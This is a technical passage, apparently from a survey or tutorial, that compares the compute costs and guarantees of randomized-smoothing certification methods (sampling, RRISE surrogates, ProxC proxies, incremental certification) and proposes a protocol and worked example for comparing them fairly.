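| Calibration | none | about 10,000 per calibration input | about 2,000 per calibration input |
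| Search for good settings | a pilot sample for each σ | extra training runs, and new targets for each σ | new calibration runs for each σ |

The label has its own line because a system that serves smoothed predictions pays for it whether or not it certifies anything.

The compute used to train the base classifier cancels out when both methods use the same one, but not in a comparison with LipNeXt, which needs its own network. A run of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt also takes far more compute than a run of a ResNet-50, so run counts are comparable only between networks of similar size.

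A method with a large one-off cost becomes the cheaper one after

m* = one-off cost / (rival's cost per input − own cost per input)

inputs. If the rival has a one-off cost too, it comes off the numerator. If the method saves nothing per input, it never recovers its one-off cost.

### RRISE on CIFAR-10

Park and colleagues classify 10,000 noisy copies of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which takes 500 million runs, and they add 42,924 for training the surrogate. Each new input then takes one run instead of 10,000, so the break-even point is 500,042,924 / 9,999, or about 50,010 inputs.

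When the targets and the rival use the same number of votes, that number cancels, and the break-even point m* is roughly the size of the training set whatever the budget. The published break-even points are 60,012 for FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and 100,022 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000. The break-even point therefore depends very little on how well the surrogate works.

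Park and colleagues report that the surrogate breaks even with adaptive sampling at 210,824 inputs for input-specific budgets and 181,392 for early stopping. Their text pairs these figures with average budgets of 5,883 and 7,281 runs, but the formula gives only about 85,000 and 69,000 inputs for those budgets. The published figures fit looser versions of the two baselines, which allow a 5% loss and average 2,373 and 2,758 runs. They therefore overstate how many inputs the surrogate needs to break even with the tighter baselines.

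Sampling with 500 votes is good enough for a user who needs only accuracy at radius 0, so it is the right baseline in that case. With this baseline, the saving per input falls from 9,999 runs to 499, and the break-even point rises to about 1.0 million inputs.

The surrogate can save runs in the same way, since its published accuracy was no lower when its training targets came from 500 votes per image. Those targets took 25 million runs, so the break-even point against 500-vote sampling returns to about 50,000 images, not counting training and calibration. Park and colleagues do not report the calibration offset for the 500-vote version, so its radii may be smaller.

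### What the published total leaves out

The training figure of 42,924 equals 98 × 3 × 146. The training set fills 98 batches of 512 images, each step counts as three runs, and training reached its best result at epoch 146. A run over a whole batch therefore counts as one run, although the targets are counted image by image. The same arithmetic exactly reproduces the published training figures for the other three datasets.

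Counted per image, the training takes 50,000 × 3 × 146 runs, or about 22 million. This is a high estimate, because RRISE trains only the last layer and the backward pass can stop there. The training images also stay the same from epoch to epoch, so a user could store the output of the earlier layers and avoid most of the work. But the count includes only the epochs up to the best one, which a user can identify only by training past it. The full 200-epoch schedule would take 30 million runs.

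The total also omits calibration. Park and colleagues calibrate on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, which takes another 10 million runs at their default budget of 10,000 votes per image.

The table gives the break-even point for several rival methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns include 22 million runs for training and 10 million for calibration.

| Rival | Runs per input | Published one-off cost | With training and calibration | The same, with 500-vote targets |
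|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 votes | 10,000 | 50,000 | 53,000 | 5,700 |
| Early stopping, 1% tolerance | 7,281 | 69,000 | 73,000 | 7,800 |
| Input-specific budgets, 1% loss | 5,883 | 85,000 | 90,000 | 9,700 |
| Early stopping, 5% tolerance | 2,758 | 181,000 | 193,000 | 21,000 |
| Input-specific budgets, 5% loss | 2,373 | 211,000 | 224,000 | 24,000 |
| Sampling, 500 votes | 500 | 1,002,000 | 1,066,000 | 114,000 |

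With 10,000-vote targets, counting the two omitted items raises every break-even point by 6%, because computing the targets takes far more runs than anything else. With 500-vote targets, counting them more than doubles every break-even point. Training for E epochs takes 3E runs per image and computing n-vote targets takes n, so training matters unless n is much larger than 3E (438 here).

Calibration needs many more runs when the user wants a stronger guarantee. Covering 500 test inputs at once with a failure probability of 0.001 takes 499,500 calibration inputs. At 10,000 votes each, these would require 5 billion runs, ten times as many as the targets.

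Calibration also takes many more runs if the user has to repeat it. Suppose the inputs drift and the user recalibrates after every 10,000 of them. Each calibration takes ten million runs, which adds 1,000 runs per input and brings the surrogate's total to 1,001. The surrogate still breaks even against 10,000-vote sampling after about 56,000 inputs, but it never does against 500-vote sampling. Calibrating with fewer votes would reduce the number of runs but increase the offset.

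Searching for good settings can add more runs than either omission. Park and colleagues reuse the same targets for every training run, so trying another learning rate takes at most 30 million runs. A new noise level σ requires new targets, because each surrogate works for only one σ. Building surrogates for four noise levels would take 2 billion runs. A sensible user would choose σ first, by sampling a few hundred inputs at each level, and then build targets only for the chosen one.

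### The two accounts of ProxC

Zargarbashi and colleagues give two figures for how much their proxy reduces the number of runs on ImageNet. The certificate alone takes one run with the proxy and 1,950 with smoothing, a 1,950-fold reduction. The label adds 50 runs to each, so the totals are 51 and 2,000, a 39-fold reduction. The second figure applies to a user who needs both a label and a certificate. ProxC-A gets both from one noisy copy, so it needs only one run in total.

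ProxC needs little one-off computation because it trains nothing. Calibrating on 500 inputs with 2,000 runs each takes a million runs, and the method then saves 1,949 runs on each new input, so it breaks even after 513 inputs. Like RRISE, it breaks even after roughly as many inputs as it had to prepare. Another radius needs no new runs, because the user can compute a new threshold from the votes and scores saved in the first calibration. Compared with smoothing with 51 votes, however, the proxy saves nothing per input and never breaks even. Smoothing with 51 votes also certifies more images at the same nominal failure level, by the estimates in the previous section.

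ProxC-H, the variant with heavier calibration, takes more compute but still far less than a surrogate. For the vision transformer, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 400 calibration inputs, each with 10,000 runs for the full certificate and up to 20,000 for the proxy's approval probability, or up to 12 million runs in total. The method would break even after about 1,200 inputs compared with full smoothing at 10,000 runs per input.

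In fallback mode, where a refusal by the proxy triggers the full certificate, the average cost per input is

50 + 1 + (share refused) × 1,950.

| Radius | Share refused | Runs per input | Speed-up over 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2% | 523 | 3.82 |
| 0.14 | 39.9% | 829 | 2.41 |
| 0.25 | 50.9% | 1,042 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 1,512 | 1.32 |

The refusals at radius 0.14 do not quite match the main results, where the proxy approves 56.11% of images and so refuses 43.9%. At that refusal rate, the speed-up would be 2.2. The difference may come from different calibration sets.

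A better proxy could not improve these figures much. At radius 0.14 the full certificate covers 70.06% of the images. A perfect proxy that approved exactly those images would still send the other 30% to the full certificate, which limits the speed-up to 3.15.

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest combining their method with early stopping, which would reduce the number of votes needed for both calibration and the fallback. The savings from the two methods overlap, because the proxy approves images with high scores. These images tend to have a large majority of the votes, so early stopping would need few votes for them anyway.

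### Runs and seconds

Run counts exaggerate the saving when a user certifies one image at a time. A graphics card processes many noisy copies in parallel, and a single run leaves most of it idle. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed both methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Surrogate, 20 layers | 18 ms |
| Sampling, 100 votes | 39 ms |
| Sampling, 1,000 votes | 129 ms |
| Sampling, 10,000 votes | 1,158 ms |
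| Sampling, 100,000 votes | 11,462 ms |

Running 1,000 votes takes only 3.3 times as long as running 100. At large budgets, each additional vote takes about 0.115 ms, so nearly 160 votes in a large batch could run in the surrogate's 18 ms. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not say whether the 18 ms includes the 100 runs that choose the label.

Based on the same timings, smoothing with 2,000 votes would take about 240 ms, and smoothing with 51 votes would take somewhat less than 39 ms. The proxy would therefore reduce the number of runs 39-fold, but the time only by a factor of roughly six or seven.

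For bulk work, the number of runs is again a good guide to the time taken, because a user can fill the graphics card with different images. The one-off work is also done in bulk. Bhardwaj and colleagues spent 180 to 190 hours sampling the training targets, at 100,000 votes per image, and 15 minutes training the smallest surrogate. In time, this surrogate breaks even with 100,000-vote sampling after about 58,000 images and with 1,000-vote sampling after about 6 million.

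The time spent on preparation is harder to recover with larger datasets. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 2019 speeds would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics card. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so computing their targets with the same number of votes per image would take about 39,000 hours. For someone who only wanted to certify the validation set, sampling it directly would take far less time.

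### When the model changes

A certificate belongs to one network. Developers often compress a network before they deploy it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or deleting the smallest ones (pruning), and the old certificates may then be false. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old votes to certify the new network:

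1. While certifying the old network, store the candidate class, its lower bound, the old network's answers and the random seeds that generated the noise.
2. Regenerate some of the same noisy copies and run the new network on them.
3. Count how often the two networks disagree, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit ζ on the probability of disagreement.
4. Subtract ζ from the old lower bound, and compute the radius from the result.

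If the old bound fails with probability at most α and the limit ζ fails with probability at most α_ζ, the new certificate fails with probability at most α + α_ζ. As with the Bonferroni correction, this holds even if the two estimates share the same noise.

The method saves runs because a probability near zero is easier to estimate than one near 0.5. Estimating a probability of 0.05 takes about a fifth as many samples as estimating one of 0.5 to the same precision. With 1,000 samples, Ugare and colleagues found average limits of 0.009 for a quantised CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for a quantised ImageNet network. Pruning a tenth of the weights gave 0.010 and 0.008.

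In the background section's example, the candidate received 90,000 of 100,000 votes, and the radius was 0.63 at σ = 0.5. If the new network disagrees with the old one on one of 1,000 noisy copies, ζ is 0.0092 at a failure level of 0.001, and the new radius is 0.61. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 votes, 900 of them for the candidate, would give a radius of only about 0.56 at the combined failure level of 0.002.

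Reusing old votes does not help when they are nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 old votes agreed and the old and new networks never disagreed on 1,000 copies, the reused bound would give a radius of 2.46σ, while 1,000 fresh unanimous votes would give 2.50σ. Ugare and colleagues therefore switch to fresh sampling when the old bound is close to 1. They also cannot certify an input that the old network failed to certify unless they sample it again from scratch.

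Their method was up to 4.1 times faster than certifying from scratch. It needs stored votes for every input, so it saves no time on new inputs, but it suits a developer who tests many compressed versions of a network on one fixed test set.

A surrogate is also specific to one base classifier, but updating the classifier need not require another 500 million runs. Park and colleagues' calibration proof holds for any predictor that was not trained on the calibration inputs, including one that learned from an older classifier. A user could therefore keep the old surrogate and recalibrate it against the new classifier's votes, which would take about 10 million runs. The offset should grow only slightly after mild quantisation, but after full retraining it might become too large for the surrogate to certify much. In either case, ProxC needs only a new calibration, which takes up to a million runs.

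### Matching the cost to the deployment

The table shows the total runs, in millions, for three workloads. The totals include training and calibration for RRISE on CIFAR-10 and assume 500 calibration inputs for ProxC.

| Method | 1,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs | 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 500 votes | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Sampling, 10,000 votes | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| RRISE, 10,000-vote targets | 532 | 532 | 542 |
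| RRISE, 500-vote targets | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| ProxC | 1.1 | 6.1 | 511 |

Sampling suits small jobs and models that change often, and is the only one of these methods with a pointwise guarantee. For a user who can accept a marginal guarantee at one fixed radius, ProxC needs the fewest total runs at 100,000 inputs. After about 1.1 million inputs, RRISE with 500-vote targets needs fewer than ProxC.

The time between model updates can matter more than the total number of inputs certified. For a service that certifies 1,000 inputs a day, RRISE takes about 53 days to make up for its one-off runs compared with 10,000-vote sampling, and almost three years compared with 500-vote sampling. If the developers retrain the classifier every month and build new 10,000-vote targets each time, RRISE never breaks even against either.

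Break-even does not matter to a user with a strict deadline. Park and colleagues motivate their surrogate with uses such as autonomous driving, where a system cannot wait more than a second for 10,000 votes, even if it certifies only a few images. But a deadline can still leave time for some sampling, such as 100 votes within a limit of 50 ms per image on the hardware that Bhardwaj and colleagues used.

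## A protocol for a fair comparison, with a worked example

A researcher can follow nine steps to find out whether a surrogate or a proxy can replace sampling for a single classifier. Most of the steps remove differences between the methods that are unrelated to the quality of their certificates.

### Step 1: fix the classifier, the noise and the test inputs

All the methods should certify the same smoothed classifier on the same inputs. Otherwise a better network can look like a better certificate.

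The way noise is added is part of the classifier. Park and colleagues add noise to the pixel values, clip them to the range from 0 to 1, and then rescale them for the network. The smoothing theorem still holds, because clipping counts as the first layer of the base classifier. But a method that skips clipping certifies a slightly different classifier with a different p_A.

The noise level σ should also be the same for sampling and for a surrogate, since both estimate the same p_A. Sun and colleagues recommend taking the best σ at each radius. This suits comparisons between training methods and comparisons with networks such as LipNeXt, which is trained separately for each radius. In either case, the researcher should choose σ on validation inputs, because choosing it by test score favours the method with more settings to try.

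Cullen and colleagues warn that results on the usual benchmarks may not carry over to other data, partly because a method's performance can depend on how the classifier's output probabilities are distributed. The comparison should therefore include a few hundred inputs from the intended application.

### Step 2: name the guarantee

The report should state which event the failure level limits, what is random, and whether the limit still holds when an attacker has changed the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues give a good example by listing, for each version of their proxy, how it chooses the label, where the randomness comes from, what the guarantee averages over and what it controls.

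The stated failure level should include every source of failure. ProxC's calibration assumes the full smoothing certificate is always correct, but that certificate can fail with probability 0.1%. Zargarbashi and colleagues calculate that including this possibility raises their limit from 5% to at most 5.1%.

### Step 3: keep the inputs and the noise apart

A surrogate needs separate sets of inputs for training, for choosing settings such as the learning rate, for calibration and for testing. If the calibration set were also used to choose the settings, the surrogate's errors on it would tend to be smaller than on new inputs. The test set should leave out the calibration inputs, although Park and colleagues kept them in theirs.

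The noise used to choose a threshold must also be separate from the noise used to test it. ProxC-H, the proxy with heavier calibration, uses one set of noisy copies to find a promising threshold. It then draws fresh noisy copies of the same calibration inputs and checks whether the risk limit holds at that threshold. The confidence bounds are valid because the method fixes the threshold before drawing the fresh noise. If the check fails, the method approves nothing, and a user who wants a second attempt must divide the allowed failure probability between the two attempts.

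### Step 4: give every method its cheapest adequate settings

For each failure level and radius of interest, the researcher should use validation inputs to find the smallest sampling budget whose certified accuracy is close to that of the full budget, for example within one percentage point. Without this step, the comparison can overstate how many votes a surrogate saves, as happened at radius 0, where 500 votes did as well as 10,000. If the user only needs a yes or no at one radius, the sampling arm should also be allowed to stop early, using a bound that remains valid under early stopping.

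The surrogate should get the same treatment. Its arm should use the best training recipe and the smallest number of votes per training image that keeps the offset low.

### Step 5: fill in a grid

A reasonable grid has budgets of 50, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 votes, and failure levels of 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. These levels include those used in the main published comparisons. A surrogate takes up only one row because it has no test-time budget to vary.

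The researcher should fill in the grid at radii of 0, σ/2 and σ, and just below each ceiling. Where a method certifies nothing, the table should give the reason, such as an offset above 0.5 or too few calibration inputs.

### Step 6: compare the methods input by input

For a single method, a score near 50% on 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 points. If two methods run on separate sets of 500 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than many of the differences in published tables.

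Running both methods on the same inputs removes much of this error, because most inputs get the same verdict from both. Let b be the share of inputs that only method A certifies, c the share that only method B certifies, and N the number of inputs. The difference between the scores is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N).

Suppose A certifies 310 of 500 images and B certifies 300. If only A certifies 11 of the images and only B certifies one, the difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.7. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 3.1, and the difference would look like noise.

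With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer than the standard error. If neither method were better, each of the 12 images would be equally likely to favour A or B. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would then occur with probability 0.006.

Even with pairing, if two methods disagree on 3% of inputs, it takes about 1,200 test inputs for a difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. This calculation covers only the choice of test inputs. A different calibration set or a newly trained surrogate could change the result by more.

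### Step 7: repeat the calibration

A researcher can measure the effect of the calibration set by drawing many random sets from one pool of inputs, as Zargarbashi and colleagues did. The report should give the mean and spread of the results across these sets, along with the worst few per cent of results. Each calibration set should be a small part of the pool, because large random subsets of one pool overlap and so vary less than fresh sets would.

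For a surrogate, the researcher should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since the offset depends on how the training turned out.

### Step 8: audit the radii

A certified accuracy can be high because the radii are too large. To check this, the researcher draws a large new sample of votes for each input, independent of those used for the certificate, and computes an upper confidence limit for p_A, the probability of the certified class. If the method's lower bound on p_A is above this limit, the method has overstated p_A.

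With 100,000 votes and a failure level of 0.001 per input, the upper limit lies about 0.0045 above the observed share when p_A is 0.7, so the audit misses smaller errors. If p_A is overstated, the smoothing theorem doesn't support the radius, though an attack wouldn't necessarily succeed.

The report should give the share of all inputs with overstated bounds, the share of certified inputs with overstated bounds, and the size of the largest errors. A marginal guarantee limits only the first of these.

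Auditing a random sample is usually enough. If m audited certificates contain no errors, the error rate among certificates is below 1 − 0.05^(1/m) with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 certificates, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, or about 300 million runs at 100,000 votes each. At strict failure levels, an audit can therefore catch serious mistakes, but assurance that the level is met has to come from a proof.

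For a proxy that doesn't estimate p_A, the equivalent audit is to run the full certificate with a larger budget on the inputs that passed the proxy.

### Step 9: publish the votes

The researcher should publish the votes for each input in the order they arrived, along with the surrogate's predictions and the list of inputs in each set. A reader can then recompute any bound at any failure level and any smaller budget, or try a stopping rule the researcher did not consider. If the file records only whether each vote went to the candidate class, 100,000 votes on each of 500 images take up about 6 megabytes.

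Running times are harder to share because they depend on the machine. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to compare methods by the resources they need, the time they take and how well the work divides among processors. They point to the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which gives entrants shared code and prescribed computing environments and compares success rates and running times. The competition covers methods that propagate bounds through a network, but so far not smoothing or bounded-sensitivity networks.

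### When the guarantees do not match

No amount of sampling turns a surrogate's average guarantee into a guarantee for each input. The researcher then has two honest options.

One option is to print separate tables. The table for users who need a guarantee at every input contains sampling and the bounded-sensitivity networks. The table for users who can accept a guarantee that holds on average can include every method, because a guarantee that holds at every input also holds on average.

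The other option is to relax the stronger method until it gives only the weaker guarantee. For smoothing at a fixed radius, this means replacing the Clopper–Pearson threshold with a calibrated one:

1. For each calibration input, draw a large sample to find out whether p_A supports the radius.
2. Draw a separate small sample, such as 100 votes, and count the votes for the candidate class.
3. Choose the lowest vote threshold for which (1 + number of unsupported inputs above it) / (M + 1) is at most α, where M is the number of calibration inputs.

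This is conformal risk control, the method behind ProxC, applied to the vote count instead of the proxy's score. The guarantee holds only for clean inputs, as a surrogate's does. An attack could shift all 100 noisy copies at once, so ProxC's correction for a single noisy copy would not be enough.

A marginal table also needs a row for a rule that approves every input, because even this rule can meet a loose enough failure level. At radius 0 on ImageNet, the full certificate rejects 21.2% of the images that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested. By their way of counting, approving every clean image would therefore fail 21.2% of the time, which satisfies a marginal level of 0.25.

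### A constructed example

Suppose σ = 0.5 and a user wants certificates at radius 0.25. An input then needs a p_A of at least Φ(0.25/0.5) = 0.6915. The inputs fall into five equal groups, with p_A = 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.999. Anyone who knew p_A exactly could certify the last four groups, which make up 80% of the inputs.

A surrogate picks the right class but overestimates its probability. In each group, the overestimate is 0.02 on 90% of inputs, 0.15 on 9% and 0.35 on 1%. Predictions are capped at 1, so the error is smaller for inputs with a high p_A. The errors over all inputs are as follows.

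| Excess of the prediction over p_A | Share of inputs | Share with this excess or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.02 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.15 | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.35 | 0.2% | 100.0% |

We assume for now that the user has plenty of calibration inputs and enough votes on each to know its p_A. The offset δ is then the smallest excess that covers a share 1 − α of the inputs. It is 0.02 at level 0.25, 0.15 at levels 0.05 and 0.01, and 0.35 at level 0.001.

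At level 0.05, the surrogate certifies an input if its prediction minus 0.15 is at least 0.6915. All inputs in the top two groups pass. A typical input with p_A = 0.80 has a prediction of 0.82 and fails, because 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67. In the groups at 0.70 and 0.80, only the tenth of inputs with the larger errors pass, so the surrogate certifies the inputs on which it is most overconfident. One in a hundred inputs with p_A = 0.55 also passes. In total, the surrogate certifies 20 + 20 + 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 44.2% of inputs.

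Smoothing with 1,000 votes needs at least 702 votes for the candidate at failure level 0.25, 716 at 0.05, 726 at 0.01 and 737 at 0.001. With 100 votes, it needs at least 73, 78, 81 and 84 at the same levels. The binomial distribution gives the chance that each group reaches these counts, and averaging over the groups gives the certified ratio.

| Method | Level 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
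| Surrogate, 1 run | 80.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing, 100 votes | 65.2% | 55.7% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| Smoothing, 1,000 votes | 69.2% | 62.8% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Smoothing, 10,000 votes | 77.6% | 71.7% | 66.2% | 62.1% |
| Smoothing, 100,000 votes | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

The surrogate is 11 points better than 1,000 votes at level 0.25 but nearly 19 points worse at level 0.05. At 0.05, even 30 votes are enough to match it, certifying 45.4% of inputs.

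The surrogate's lead at radius 0.25 also depends on the choice of radius. The group with p_A = 0.70 lies just above the threshold for that radius, so smoothing needs many votes to certify it. At radius 0.3 the required p_A is 0.726, which this group doesn't reach. The surrogate then certifies 62.2% and smoothing with 1,000 votes certifies 60.1%, but 2.2 points of the surrogate's total come from inputs whose p_A is too low to justify certification.

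Calibration also affects the comparison. With 10,000 votes per calibration input and a failure level of 0.001 for each bound, the sampling margin would raise the offset at level 0.25 from 0.02 to about 0.036. A typical input with p_A = 0.70 would then fail, and the surrogate's 80.2% would fall to 62.2%, below smoothing with 1,000 votes.

A small calibration set can also make the surrogate look better than it is. With 1,000 inputs, about 8% of calibration sets give an offset of 0.05 at level 0.05, instead of 0.15. The surrogate then certifies 62.2% of inputs instead of 44.2%, but its true failure rate is 6%. A researcher who calibrated only once could publish the 62.2% figure without knowing that it came from an unlucky set.

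### The same example with matched guarantees

The guarantees match as well as the failure levels if both methods use a calibrated threshold for radius 0.25 and the failure level limits the average failure rate over clean inputs. The surrogate then approves an input if its prediction is above the threshold, and smoothing approves it if enough of its 100 votes agree. The numbers in brackets are the share of all inputs that get an unsupported approval.

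| Method | Level 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 1 run | 100% (20%) | 82.0% (2.0%) | 80.2% (0.2%) | 42.2% (0.0%) |
| Smoothing, 100 votes | 100% (20%) | 84.7% (4.8%) | 79.3% (0.9%) | 72.7% (0.1%) |

At a failure level of 0.25, both methods may certify every input, because only 20% of inputs lack the necessary p_A. At 0.05, smoothing has the higher total only because it issues more unsupported certificates. Excluding those, both methods certify about 80% of inputs.

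At a failure level of 0.01, the surrogate does slightly better with a single run than smoothing does with 100 votes. Most of the surrogate's loss at 0.05 and 0.01 in the earlier table came from using one offset for every radius. A user who cares about only one radius, and can accept a guarantee that holds on average, should therefore calibrate the surrogate for that radius. At 0.001, smoothing is ahead by 30 points because the surrogate has to abstain on any input that resembles its worst errors.

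### The cost of a full grid

This protocol may need more computing power than most researchers have. A paper may compare several training methods at several noise levels, and votes from a large language model take a lot of computation. Cullen and colleagues accept that rigorous comparisons of computing requirements will take more experiments than certification papers usually contain.

Reusing stored votes avoids most of the extra computation. Separate runs for every combination of eight budgets and four failure levels would take 577,800 votes per input. With stored votes, the 100,000 votes for the largest budget are enough. For 500 inputs, this reduces the total from 289 million votes to 50 million. At the speed Bhardwaj and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, 50 million votes take about an hour and a half.

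The same votes can be reused to audit the surrogate, since its radii don't depend on them, but auditing sampling requires separate votes. The surrogate's entries at all four levels and the repeated calibration splits come from one sorted list of calibration errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that once they had stored the network's outputs, they could run the remaining calculations on an ordinary processor.

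A researcher with less compute can use 10,000 votes on all 500 inputs and extend the sample to 100,000 on a random 100 of them, which takes 14 million runs. If even 1,000 votes per input are too many, the grid can stop earlier, provided the table shows the ceiling on the radius. Stored votes cannot be reused at a new noise level, so it is reasonable to test one σ thoroughly and state that only one was tested.

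### A one-page report

| Item | What to report | In the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and noise | network, training noise, σ, clipping and rescaling | σ = 0.5 |
| Test inputs | source, number, how chosen | five equal groups by p_A |
| Guarantee | the event, what is random, clean or attacked inputs | smoothing: each input; surrogate: average over clean inputs |
| Calibration | number of inputs, votes on each, offset at each level | ample data; offsets 0.02, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35 |
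| Spread over calibration sets | mean, spread and worst splits | with 1,000 inputs at level 0.05, 62.2% instead of 44.2% for 8% of sets |
| Test-time procedure | runs for the label, runs for the certificate, bound, stopping rule | fixed budgets, Clopper–Pearson, class chosen separately |
| Grid | certified accuracy and ratio by budget, level and radius, with ceilings | at radius 0.25, surrogate 80.2% to 0%; 1,000 votes 69.2% to 60.1% |
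| Paired difference | share certified by only one method, in each direction, with standard error | at level 0.05, only 100-vote smoothing 14.2%, only surrogate 2.6%; error 1.8 points for 500 inputs |
| Audit | sample size, overstated bounds among all and among certified inputs, largest error | at level 0.25, surrogate overstates p_A on 8% of inputs, by up to 0.33 |
| Approving everything | share of unsupported approvals | 20% at radius 0.25 |
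| Cost | one-off runs, runs per input, seconds, memory, hardware | 1 run per input against 100 to 100,000 |
| Files | votes in order, surrogate predictions, lists of inputs in each set, code | group probabilities and error sizes |
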